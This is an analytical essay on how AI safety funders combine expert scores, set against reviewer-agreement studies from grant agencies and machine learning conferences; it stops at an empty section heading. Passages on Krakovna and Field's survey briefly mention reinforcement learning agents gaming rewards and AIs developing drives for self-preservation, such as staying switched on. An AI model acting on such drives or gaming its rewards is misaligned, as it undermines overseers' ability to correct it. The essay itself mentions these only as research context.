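According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), one fund manager acted as principal investigator for each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved grants whose average score was above a threshold, which had historically been 2.0 to 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 as money ran short. *Our grantmaking process*, from ARM Fund, a related fund run by the same team, gives almost the same rule, with a likely threshold of 2.5 to 3.

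This rule did not divide money in proportion to scores. A project that scored 4.5 was not entitled to a larger grant than one that scored 3, and an agenda's share of the budget depended on how many good applicants it attracted. An error in a score mattered only if it moved the average across the threshold, so managers didn't try to score clear cases precisely.

Averaging can remove a lot of noise under such a rule. Suppose a worthless proposal deserves a score of 0, and each manager's score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single manager would score it above 2.5 about 11% of the time, while the average of five managers' scores would exceed 2.5 about 0.3% of the time.

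The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) seldom got the full benefit of combining several managers' ratings. In 2019, it mixed independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus, but applications then grew much faster than the staff. Bergal, the departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that by default only one manager looked at each application, with Bergal as a second reader. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, which Bergal said had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Most decisions in that period were therefore probably nearly as noisy as a single rating. Since different managers handled different applications, an applicant could also lose out by being assigned a harsh manager.

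At the ARM Fund, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they scored. That saves time and passes on whatever the investigator has learned, but it also passes on the investigator's mistakes, so averaging the scores cancels less error.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that a shortage of evaluators' hours is not the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. Its author worries more about whether the field can notice important considerations it has underrated, and extra raters from the same field would probably overlook them too.

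Averaging can also reject the kind of project that Karnofsky wants to fund. If a specialist gives an unfamiliar project a 5 and four colleagues who don't understand it give it a 1, the average is 1.8 and the project is rejected. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager wondered whether the fund should seek more consensus or "fund anything that at least one manager is excited about", and suggested looking back at grants whose scores had varied widely to find out.

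The second policy would lead to many more mistakes. In the example of the worthless proposal, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the five managers will score it above 2.5, and an 11% chance that at least one will score it above 4. Backing the lone enthusiast makes sense when that person knows something the others don't. The scores can't show whether they do, but a discussion might. A funder can also let several people each direct a share of the money, roughly as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

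### Several stages at the Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a more elaborate process for the first round of its Alignment Project, an international programme that now has £27 million for alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

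The first screen removed about 700 applications, while the later stages removed 41. A screen has to be quick, so its scores are likely to be the noisiest, and the applications it rejects get no further review. Suppose the screening scores had a reliability of 0.3, about the same as the least reliable Swiss assessors, and no shared bias. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, a screen that keeps 101 of 800 applications will keep about 27 of the best 60. A random draw would keep seven or eight of them. Even poor ratings can do far better than chance, though in this example more than half of the best proposals would never get a thorough reading.

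Fixed criteria reduce noise by making assessors look for the same things, but they can also create shared bias. For instance, if assessors interpret feasibility as the likelihood of a result within two years, they will all mark down slow theoretical agendas.

Helping shortlisted applicants should make the final ratings depend less on who writes a good proposal. It may improve the research itself, but it may also move proposals closer to what the funder's staff already believe. A moderation board can then compare reviews, allow for a harsh reviewer and question a low score that seems to rest on a misunderstanding, although a persuasive member can lead the whole board into the same error.

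UK AISI used ratings to choose projects, but it also wanted variety. The 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, which it says reflects its belief that alignment needs many disciplines. A funder can deliberately keep its portfolio broad and weight by ratings within it.

### Unwritten criteria and missing feedback

All of this assumes that the people giving the scores are good at it. In 2025, a critic from policy advocacy argued that the largest AI safety funders had little reason to think so. The critic said the funders judged most governance applications informally, without a written scoring rubric, and gave applicants little idea of what would count as success. The criticism concerned grants for AI governance, not technical research, and several of the funders had rejected the critic's own organisation.

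The critic wanted funders to set out their criteria, assign points to each and have independent judges score the applications, as many ordinary foundations and public agencies do. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing. The LTFF's single score did not meet this standard, since a manager biased toward research over advocacy could score applications according to that bias.

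The critic also complained that grantmakers cannot learn from experience. Unlike a funder of malaria control, which can see whether malaria declines, a funder of AI governance may never find out whether a paper or a meeting with officials made a catastrophe less likely, so years of practice may not improve its judgment.

Technical funders are somewhat better off, since they get feedback on experiments, though not on whole agendas. A rubric would help them by reducing the noise from one rater caring most about track record and another about novelty. But someone has to decide how many points each criterion gets without knowing which criteria predict success, and a rubric that rewards publications would reinforce any existing bias toward work that produces clean papers.

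Some funders have published criteria. The ARM Fund lists the factors its managers consider, including a project's theory of change, its track record and the risk that it will speed up dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy published a similar list for governance grants, though neither funder assigned points to the items.

Grantmakers gave the critic several replies. One feared that groups would game explicit targets, so that a group judged on its meetings with legislators would arrange many pointless ones. A Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) manager said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles and so had no universal criteria. Another grantmaker had once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think this was too hard to do well. In correspondence, an LTFF representative guessed that managers made explicit calculations of this kind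 for 5–20% of grants. Karnofsky had also argued in 2016 that staff who expect to defend every grant in public will avoid those with a complicated case.

These are fair reasons not to publish a rigid formula, but weaker reasons not to record private predictions, which applicants could not game and the funder could check later. Stein-Perlman puts numbers on projects whenever he can but admits he has no good feedback loops. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to an outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have a track record.

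None of these funders appears to have published how closely its raters agree. The LTFF could have calculated this for any application that two or more managers scored. Its managers have said informally that they usually agreed about the best grants, partly because the fund tended to select people who reasoned alike. They also said they disagreed more when a project's route to reducing risk was indirect. Even the full set of scores would be hard to interpret, because the managers were precise only about applications near the threshold.

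## The case that experts disagree because they start from different premises

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund agreed partly because the fund had selected people who reasoned alike. Experts who reason differently will agree less, even if they all rate carefully. Some researchers therefore think that much of the disagreement over agendas comes from differences in what experts believe about AI or want from the research. If so, averaging their scores discards information that a funder could use.

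### How careful experts reach opposite rankings

In her 2017 essay, Krakovna gives the most attention to assumptions about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. If future systems use similar algorithms, they will have more severe versions of some current safety problems, and today's solutions should partly carry over. Reinforcement learning agents already find ways to collect rewards without doing what their designers wanted, and a more capable agent of the same kind would presumably find cleverer ones. Researchers who expect this similarity have good reason to experiment on current systems, while those who expect very different systems will prefer theory that derives safety from first principles. Krakovna's impression was that safety researchers in industry expected more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for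 theoretical work.

Suppose two experts agree that testing current systems is worth 10 units if future systems resemble them and 2 if they don't, since some lessons would carry over anyway. They also agree that agent foundations is worth 3 units in the first case and 8 in the second. They differ only on how likely future systems are to resemble current ones.

| | Expert who thinks resemblance 90% likely | Expert who thinks it 20% likely |
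|---|---|---|
| Testing current systems | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Agent foundations | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The ranking reverses at a probability of about 46%. The experts disagree about the future of AI, but an analyst who saw only these four scores would conclude that they disagree about the agendas.

Krakovna's other assumptions can divide experts in the same way. Some researchers want to define safety concepts directly, and one attempt to formalise an AI system's impact broke the world down into about 20 billion variables. Others want the system to learn such concepts from human feedback, which is how researchers taught an AI system to do a backflip. An expert who expects advanced AI to consist of many separately trained parts can hope to use some parts to check the others, but that plan won't help if, as other experts may expect, advanced AI is a single unified agent.

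She concluded that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She valued MIRI's controversial work because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. On this view, an agenda's value depends partly on what other groups are doing, which an expert who scores each agenda separately may miss. But someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. Several of them are factual claims, so experts should revise them as AI develops.

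### Reasonable disagreement among reviewers

The philosopher Carole Lee argued in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) that reviewers can properly disagree, although researchers who measure agreement between reviewers often treat low figures as damning. She drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who held that scientists share criteria for a good theory, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but interpret and weigh them differently. Reviewers of alignment proposals may do the same with tractability and importance. Two reviewers could give an agenda the same scores on both criteria and still disagree about whether to fund it, because they weigh the criteria differently.

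Reviewers with different expertise can also agree less for good reasons. A funder might ask a mathematician and a machine learning engineer to read the same proposal because each will notice problems the other would miss.

Lee argued that nobody can tell how much disagreement among reviewers is arbitrary without studying how they interpret and apply their criteria. She did not claim that most of it is reasonable. Her argument is a reason not to infer bad judgment from low agreement alone, but it gives funders no reason to assume that the judgment is good.

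### Two clusters of belief

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some direct evidence about the premises of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

Field groups the answers into two clusters, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophic risk is overblown. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

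Professional groups differed too. Safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on the claim that we can always turn AIs off. The averages were 3.6 and 2.4, respectively, on whether existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. That question is close to Krakovna's assumption about similarity, and anyone who answers no has a reason to discount experiments on today's models.

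Field did not ask about research agendas, though, so the survey cannot show that these beliefs determine how experts rank agendas. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, the people a funder would normally consult, and most of those were recruited through a single fellowship. There were too few of them to reveal much about divisions among safety researchers. The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other, so many respondents must have held a mixture of views.

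Field also suspects that people are sceptical about AI risk more because they are unfamiliar with safety research than because they reject its premises. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a funder could reduce the disagreement by giving every rater the same background reading. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about safety, and the short passages Field included in the survey barely changed anyone's opinions.

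### The funder must still choose

A funder who accepts that experts disagree because they start from different premises still has to decide how to allocate a budget. Two experts may hold conflicting but equally sensible premises about future AI systems. At least one of them is wrong, and money spent on research based on a mistaken premise may achieve little.

In the example of the two experts, the funder can take the values they agree on and supply its own probability that future systems will resemble present ones. If it puts that probability at 50%, testing current systems is worth 6 units and agent foundations 5.5. This replaces a question about the value of agendas with one about the future of AI, which may be easier to answer because more people have studied it and new evidence arrives every year.

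More evidence about AI won't resolve disagreements about goals. One expert may care almost exclusively about preventing human extinction, while another cares just as much about preventing a government from using AI to seize permanent power. To choose which of them to follow, a funder has to decide what it wants its money to achieve.

Experts can also adopt premises because they justify the work they already prefer. Someone who enjoys mathematics may have talked themselves into the view of AI that makes mathematics most useful, and would defend it sincerely. A funder who attributes every disagreement to different premises will never identify experts with poor judgment.

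### How to tell premises from noise

Two additions to an ordinary survey would help separate differences in premises from error. The first is to have the same experts rate the same agendas again after perhaps two or three months. The delay should be long enough for them to forget their scores and short enough that new research hasn't given them good reasons to change their minds. Showing the agendas in a different order would make the earlier scores harder to remember.

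Suppose single-rating reliability is 0.2 and each expert's two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. Lasting personal views then account for 0.5 of the variance in scores, and one-off error accounts for the remaining 0.3. If the two sets correlated at only 0.25, lasting views would account for 0.05 and one-off error for 0.75. Premises could then explain hardly any of the disagreement, and the funder would do best to average more ratings.

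Lasting disagreement could come from prejudice as well as from different premises, so the survey should also ask for ratings that depend on stated premises. Each expert would first estimate how likely future systems are to resemble present ones, then score every agenda twice, once assuming that they will and once assuming that they won't. If the experts disagree because of that premise, their scores should move much closer together under each assumption. If the scores stay just as far apart, the cause is something else, perhaps a premise that nobody listed or favouritism.

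Three yes-or-no premises produce eight combinations, so scoring twenty agendas under each would take 160 ratings. A survey could therefore test only one or two premises at a time. Experts may also rate carelessly when asked to imagine a future they consider absurd. Repeating some of the conditional questions in the second survey would reveal this.

Field measured respondents' beliefs before and after they read a passage, but in a single sitting. The changes were small, which could mean that respondents' beliefs were stable or that they remembered their answers from a few minutes earlier.

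### What averaging does to divided experts

When experts have opposing premises, the agenda with the highest average score can be one that none of them would put first. If one expert scores three agendas 5, 1 and 4, and another scores them 1, 5 and 4, the averages are 3, 3 and 4, so the third agenda scores highest even though both experts rank it second.

The third agenda, the compromise, is the best bet if the scores are proportional to expected benefit and the two experts are equally likely to be right. But people seldom use a five-point scale that way. Suppose a score of 5 stands for 100 units of benefit, a 4 for 10 and a 1 for nothing. The average benefit is then 50 for each expert's favourite and 10 for the compromise. Averaging scores is most dangerous when the best agendas are many times better than the good ones, as some grantmakers believe, and the rating scale hides the difference.

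### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, uses a method that gives less weight to compromise choices. Its "S-process", short for simulation process, works roughly as follows:

1. The funder chooses a group of evaluators, called recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a variety of perspectives and left part of the selection to chance.
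2. Each recommender studies the applications and gives each one a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021 recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values deferring to each of them.
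5. Software simulates what would happen if the funder delegated money in various ways. In the 2021 version, simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever application they thought would use it best.
6. The funder considers the results and can adjust the final amounts.

According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, whose author has taken part repeatedly, the only change to the core process since then is a preliminary round of evaluation.

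Suppose two recommenders have $800,000 each. One values the first dollar to an interpretability lab at 10 units, to an evaluations group at 6 and to a theory group at 1. The other values the first dollar to theory at 10, evaluations at 6 and interpretability at 1. For both recommenders, the value of each further dollar to a group falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the group has $2 million. The first recommender gives everything to interpretability, because the value of the next dollar there doesn't drop to 6 units until the lab has $800,000. The second gives everything to theory for the same reason, so the evaluations group gets nothing. If the funder averaged the two recommenders' valuations and used them to allocate the same $1.6 million, evaluations would get about $620,000 and the other two about $490,000 each.

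By their own figures, both recommenders should prefer the averaged result. Each values the averaged budget at about 7.9 million units and the simulated one at about 7.0 million, because each considers the other's $800,000 in the simulated budget nearly wasted. They could discover this in discussion and agree to fund evaluations together. The S-process does better than averaging when a recommender's enthusiasm reflects knowledge the others lack, or when the curves understate how good the best projects are.

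The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that the S-process favours projects that excite at least one recommender. A Long-Term Future Fund manager considered a similar policy of funding whatever any one manager liked. The S-process usefully limits each recommender's budget, so backing a doubtful project means giving up something else. But if most disagreement is one-off error, the S-process will fund many of each recommender's biggest mistakes.

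The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. They recommended $34.33 million, compared with about $2 million in late 2019, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million, much of which went to policy and other work outside technical alignment.

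The groups often chose differently. Of the 88 grants on the published list, 30 came entirely from a single track. MIRI got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. Recommenders could not veto one another's choices, so the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was allotted $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant.

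The fund also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated money using the average of everyone's curves. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation for which none of the three tracks recommended more than $170,000. It gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grants. Its $3.58 million budget could not have covered everything, but the results still show how much an average can differ from the choices of the people behind it.

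Tallinn's own judgment mattered a great deal. The fund had expected recommenders in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million per track. Freedom's recommenders directed $13.99 million, and Fairness's directed $1.8 million. These totals show that a funder who delegates still has to decide whom to trust, and his ratings of recommenders may be noisy too. The totals don't measure how much Tallinn values freedom or fairness, because recommenders frequently looked beyond their own track's theme.

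The process also depends on honesty. Recommenders who expect others to fund a good project could understate its value and save the money for their own favourites. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* credits SFF's participants with refusing to game the system and shutting out people who try. Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need. Under the straight-line curves of 2021, giving more money to a group that could use $1 million still looked half as valuable after it had received $500,000, while giving more to a group that could use only $500,000 looked worthless.

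How the method selects projects depends on how much money is available. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications as a recommender in 2021, but seeing more good ones in 2025 than the round could fully fund. When money is plentiful, a project only has to convince one recommender that funding it is better than saving the money for later, but when money is short, it has to beat that recommender's other favourites.

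### Dividing money among outlooks

Open Philanthropy has used a related approach, which it calls worldview diversification, to divide money among whole causes. In a 2016 essay it defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. It estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as its best charity for people if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens don't matter at all. It chose to put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

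The argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money does only twice as much good. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting it all behind the best worldview achieves 10. With these returns, the best worldview would have to be more than nine times as good as each of the others for concentrating the money to do more good. The essay presents the twofold figure as a rough intuition and acknowledges that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. It recommends spreading money to large funders who are very uncertain, but not to someone giving $100,000 a year.

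Open Philanthropy stressed that diversification did not mean giving every cause an equal share. It generally funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more good elsewhere. In the S-process, by contrast, people with different outlooks each choose grants, and a project can get funded with one strong supporter.

Either method can produce a very different budget from an equal split among agendas. Suppose a funder has $12 million for interpretability, debate, agent foundations and dangerous-capability evaluations. An equal split gives each $3 million. If the funder instead gives $6 million to each of two experts, one might put $4 million into interpretability and $2 million into debate, while the other puts everything into agent foundations. Evaluations get nothing, because neither expert thinks they are the best use of the money. Relabelling interpretability as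 three agendas would double its budget under an equal split, but not here, since the first expert would still want to spend $4 million on it.

The choice of experts can bring back the same problem. If the funder invites two more people who think like the first and gives all four equal shares, the share for the supporter of agent foundations drops from $6 million to $3 million, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A funder can prevent this by setting a budget for each outlook before choosing how many people represent it.

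## How far reviewers agree when they score the same research

For decades, researchers have measured how much reviewers of grant proposals and scientific papers agree. Most of the figures are low, but they vary depending on which proposals the reviewers scored and whether the reviewers talked to each other first.

### Twenty-five cancer grants

In the best-known study, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged their own review meetings because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps its meetings confidential. They recruited experienced NIH reviewers, formed four panels and gave them 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after the applicants revised them. The panels read the earlier, rejected versions of those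 nine.

In 2018 Pier and several of the same colleagues published a closer look at what 43 reviewers had written and scored on their own. Each application had two to four scores, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The team measured agreement in three ways:

- The intraclass correlation was 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.
- Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce, was also close to 0. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas*, anything below 0.7 falls short of the usual standard.
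- Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications.

The scores didn't even separate the applications that NIH had funded immediately from those it had first turned down.

The reviewers disagreed in their written critiques too, and they converted similar lists of weaknesses into different scores. One investigator, quoted in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), was surprised that each reviewer was consistent across applications but different reviewers followed different rules. One reviewer might give a 3 to an application with five weaknesses, while another might give it a 6. A funder could reduce that problem by defining the scores more precisely, but this would not help much if reviewers also disagree about what the strengths and weaknesses are.

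The estimate of zero may be partly chance, because each application had so few scores. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used an experiment with far more. In it, 412 scientists each scored three of 48 NIH proposals, so each proposal got about 26 reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission and half only on resubmission. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Both figures imply that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.08, which is low but above zero.

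Reviewers agreed least on the questions most like those an alignment funder asks. Rating a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can all count the same publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts make ratings reliable without necessarily making them valid.

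### A narrow range of quality

Every application in both studies eventually won funding, and the National Cancer Institute funds about one application in ten. Erosheva and colleagues argued in their reply that these results are weak evidence of how well reviewers agree across all the applications an agency receives.

Suppose that across all applications, differences in quality contribute 34 units of variance to individual scores and everything else contributes 66. The reliability of a single rating is then 34/100, or 0.34. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance among the best tenth of applications is only about a sixth as large, or 6 units. The reviewers are as careful as before, so the other 66 units remain, and reliability within this group falls to 6/72, or 0.08.

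The figure of 0.34 is realistic. In the fuller 2021 version of their reply, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found the same figure for 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality, using the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. The figure was 0.37 for 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. When they kept only the top two thirds of either set, the estimate dropped to zero.

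That last result overstates how much the narrow range of applications lowered agreement in Pier's study. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores they then analysed. Choosing the highest averages reduces differences due to luck as well as quality, which lowers the estimate further. Pier's reviewers scored applications that other people had selected, with some mistakes. If an agency picks the tenth of applications with the highest average from three reviewers, about half the variance in quality remains, and new reviewers should have a reliability of about 0.20. Nine of Pier's 25 applications were also versions that NIH had rejected, so the range was wider than in the top tenth. The narrow range therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the near-zero agreement.

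The full sets also suggest that reviewers are better at separating bad proposals from mediocre ones than good from excellent. The estimates stayed at or near zero for roughly the top 70% of applications, but only for roughly the worst 40% to 45%. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern, with pairs of reviewers agreeing about whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of that gap is due to the high threshold for funding. Two reviewers can score a poor application very differently and still both reject it, while a small difference over a good one can put them on opposite sides of the threshold. Even so, the pattern gives some support to Fang and Casadevall's plan to have experts remove the weak applications and then choose among the rest by lottery.

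### Proposals of every quality

Studies that include weak proposals mostly report figures lower than those of Erosheva and colleagues but well above zero. In older comparisons at the US National Science Foundation, single-rating reliability ranged from about 0.18 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes this range as the reliability of averaged ratings, but other authors treat it as the reliability of single ratings.

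Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) studied 10,023 ratings from the Australian Research Council. They called low agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review, as quoted in *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). A single rating had a reliability of about 0.15, and the average of the roughly four reviews per proposal had a reliability of 0.44. Marsh and his co-authors concluded that funding decisions depended substantially on chance. But the council had already removed roughly the weakest fifth of proposals, which lowers the measured reliability, and 0.44 is far better than random selection.

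Hesselberg and colleagues have since collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which gave their mean scores a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

| Proposals scored | Number | Single-rating reliability |
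|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 |
| Australian Research Council, weakest removed | 2,331 | 0.15 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 |
| NIH, all applications | 2,076 | 0.34 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 |
| NIH, eventually funded (Forscher and colleagues) | 48 | about 0.08 |
| NIH, eventually funded (Pier's 2018 study) | 25 | 0 |

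Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers differed from the average for each application by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. Yet reliability there was also the lowest of the four, at 0.18, because most applications got similar scores and there was little difference to detect. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union fellowship programme and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly all the proposals are good, reviewers can give nearly identical scores without being able to tell which is best.

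Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting for each reviewer's harshness would reduce the disagreement in Norway by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to the pairing of reviewer and application. Some of this may come from different premises and some from one-off error, but the two can't be separated when each reviewer scores an application only once. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more debatable points or received harder applications. A funder who replaces generalists with specialists may therefore get scores that are better informed but agree less.

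### Why discussion helps within a panel but not between panels

Most funders let reviewers discuss proposals before making a decision. In Pier's mock panels, which followed the NIH procedure, three reviewers scored each application in advance, and the panel discussed the better-scoring half. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other panelists scored the application privately.

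Discussion made each panel look far more reliable. Average agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 in the final scores. But agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Among the applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

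Two panels scored the same application, and both began with an average of 3.0. One panel also finished at 3.0. In the other, the three reviewers had moved to 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three immediately changed to a worse score of 5, which was also the panel's final average.

Pier and colleagues call remarks like this "score calibration talk" and counted 71 instances, lasting about 31 minutes in total. Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), a presentation of the results, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the time a panel spent on such talk and how far its scores converged. There were only four panels, so the exact figure means little, but it is plausible that such talk makes scores converge. NIH labels its scores with words like "exceptional" and "outstanding" and leaves reviewers to decide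 what they mean. Each panel works out its own definitions, which other panels don't share.

After a meeting, the members of a panel may all make the same error, which averaging their scores would not remove, so a panel of ten can behave more like one rater. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the final alpha of 0.67 would give a panel of ten a reliability of 0.95, but the other panels' scores suggest that the real figure was near zero, at least for these strong applications.

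The study was small, and only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. But Pier and colleagues cite an earlier Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability there either. Meetings can still be useful, since a reviewer may point out a fatal flaw that the others missed. However, an alignment funder who wants to know how far its experts agree should record their scores before they talk.

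### Two committees, one paper

The cleanest test of reviewer agreement comes from machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research. NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences, twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

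| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Decisions that would differ by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If both had picked at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. The 2021 figures also include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, all counted as agreements. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of decisions, compared with about 39% expected by chance.

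Many of the split decisions involved papers near the acceptance threshold. If borderline acceptances and borderline rejections count as agreement, the share of split decisions in 2021 falls to 16.0%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ. But for 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions, so experts who all agree with each other may still disagree with another group.

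The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. This result matters more to a funder who backs only the top few agendas than to one who just excludes the bottom half.

The two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion hardly brought them closer together. They should have converged more if discussion had mainly spread correct information about the papers.

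These correlations also give an estimate for single reviewers. Most papers probably had four reviews per committee in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). If averages of four reviews correlate at 0.575, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-rating reliability of about 0.25, which is typical of grant review. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variance in a reviewer's score in 2014, after correcting for the reviewer's harshness, came from quality that all reviewers recognised. Their figure may be higher because reviewers' scores move closer together when they discuss a paper, and a statistical model can wrongly count this as agreement about quality. Huang warns of the same problem in estimates from another conference, ICLR.

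As of October 2026, Huang had found no repeat of the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS since 2021. Huang used ICLR's published scores to simulate a second committee for each paper from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that 20–25% of decisions would differ. When tested against the 2021 experiment, the simulation somewhat underestimated the disagreement, so the true share may be a little higher.

In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker use pre-discussion scores to estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. The papers had become harder to tell apart, with fewer clear favourites and more scores close to the acceptance line. Reviewers had not become more erratic, at least up to 2025. The narrowing range that Erosheva and colleagues described therefore seems to have affected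 a whole conference.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated discussion by changing reviewers' scores in the way real reviewers change theirs, without adding new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the selection got worse. In the 2025 simulation, the share of selected papers that deserved their places fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussion can add information, so it may lead to better selections than this, but the simulation shows that rising agreement doesn't prove that it has.

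### From proposals to agendas

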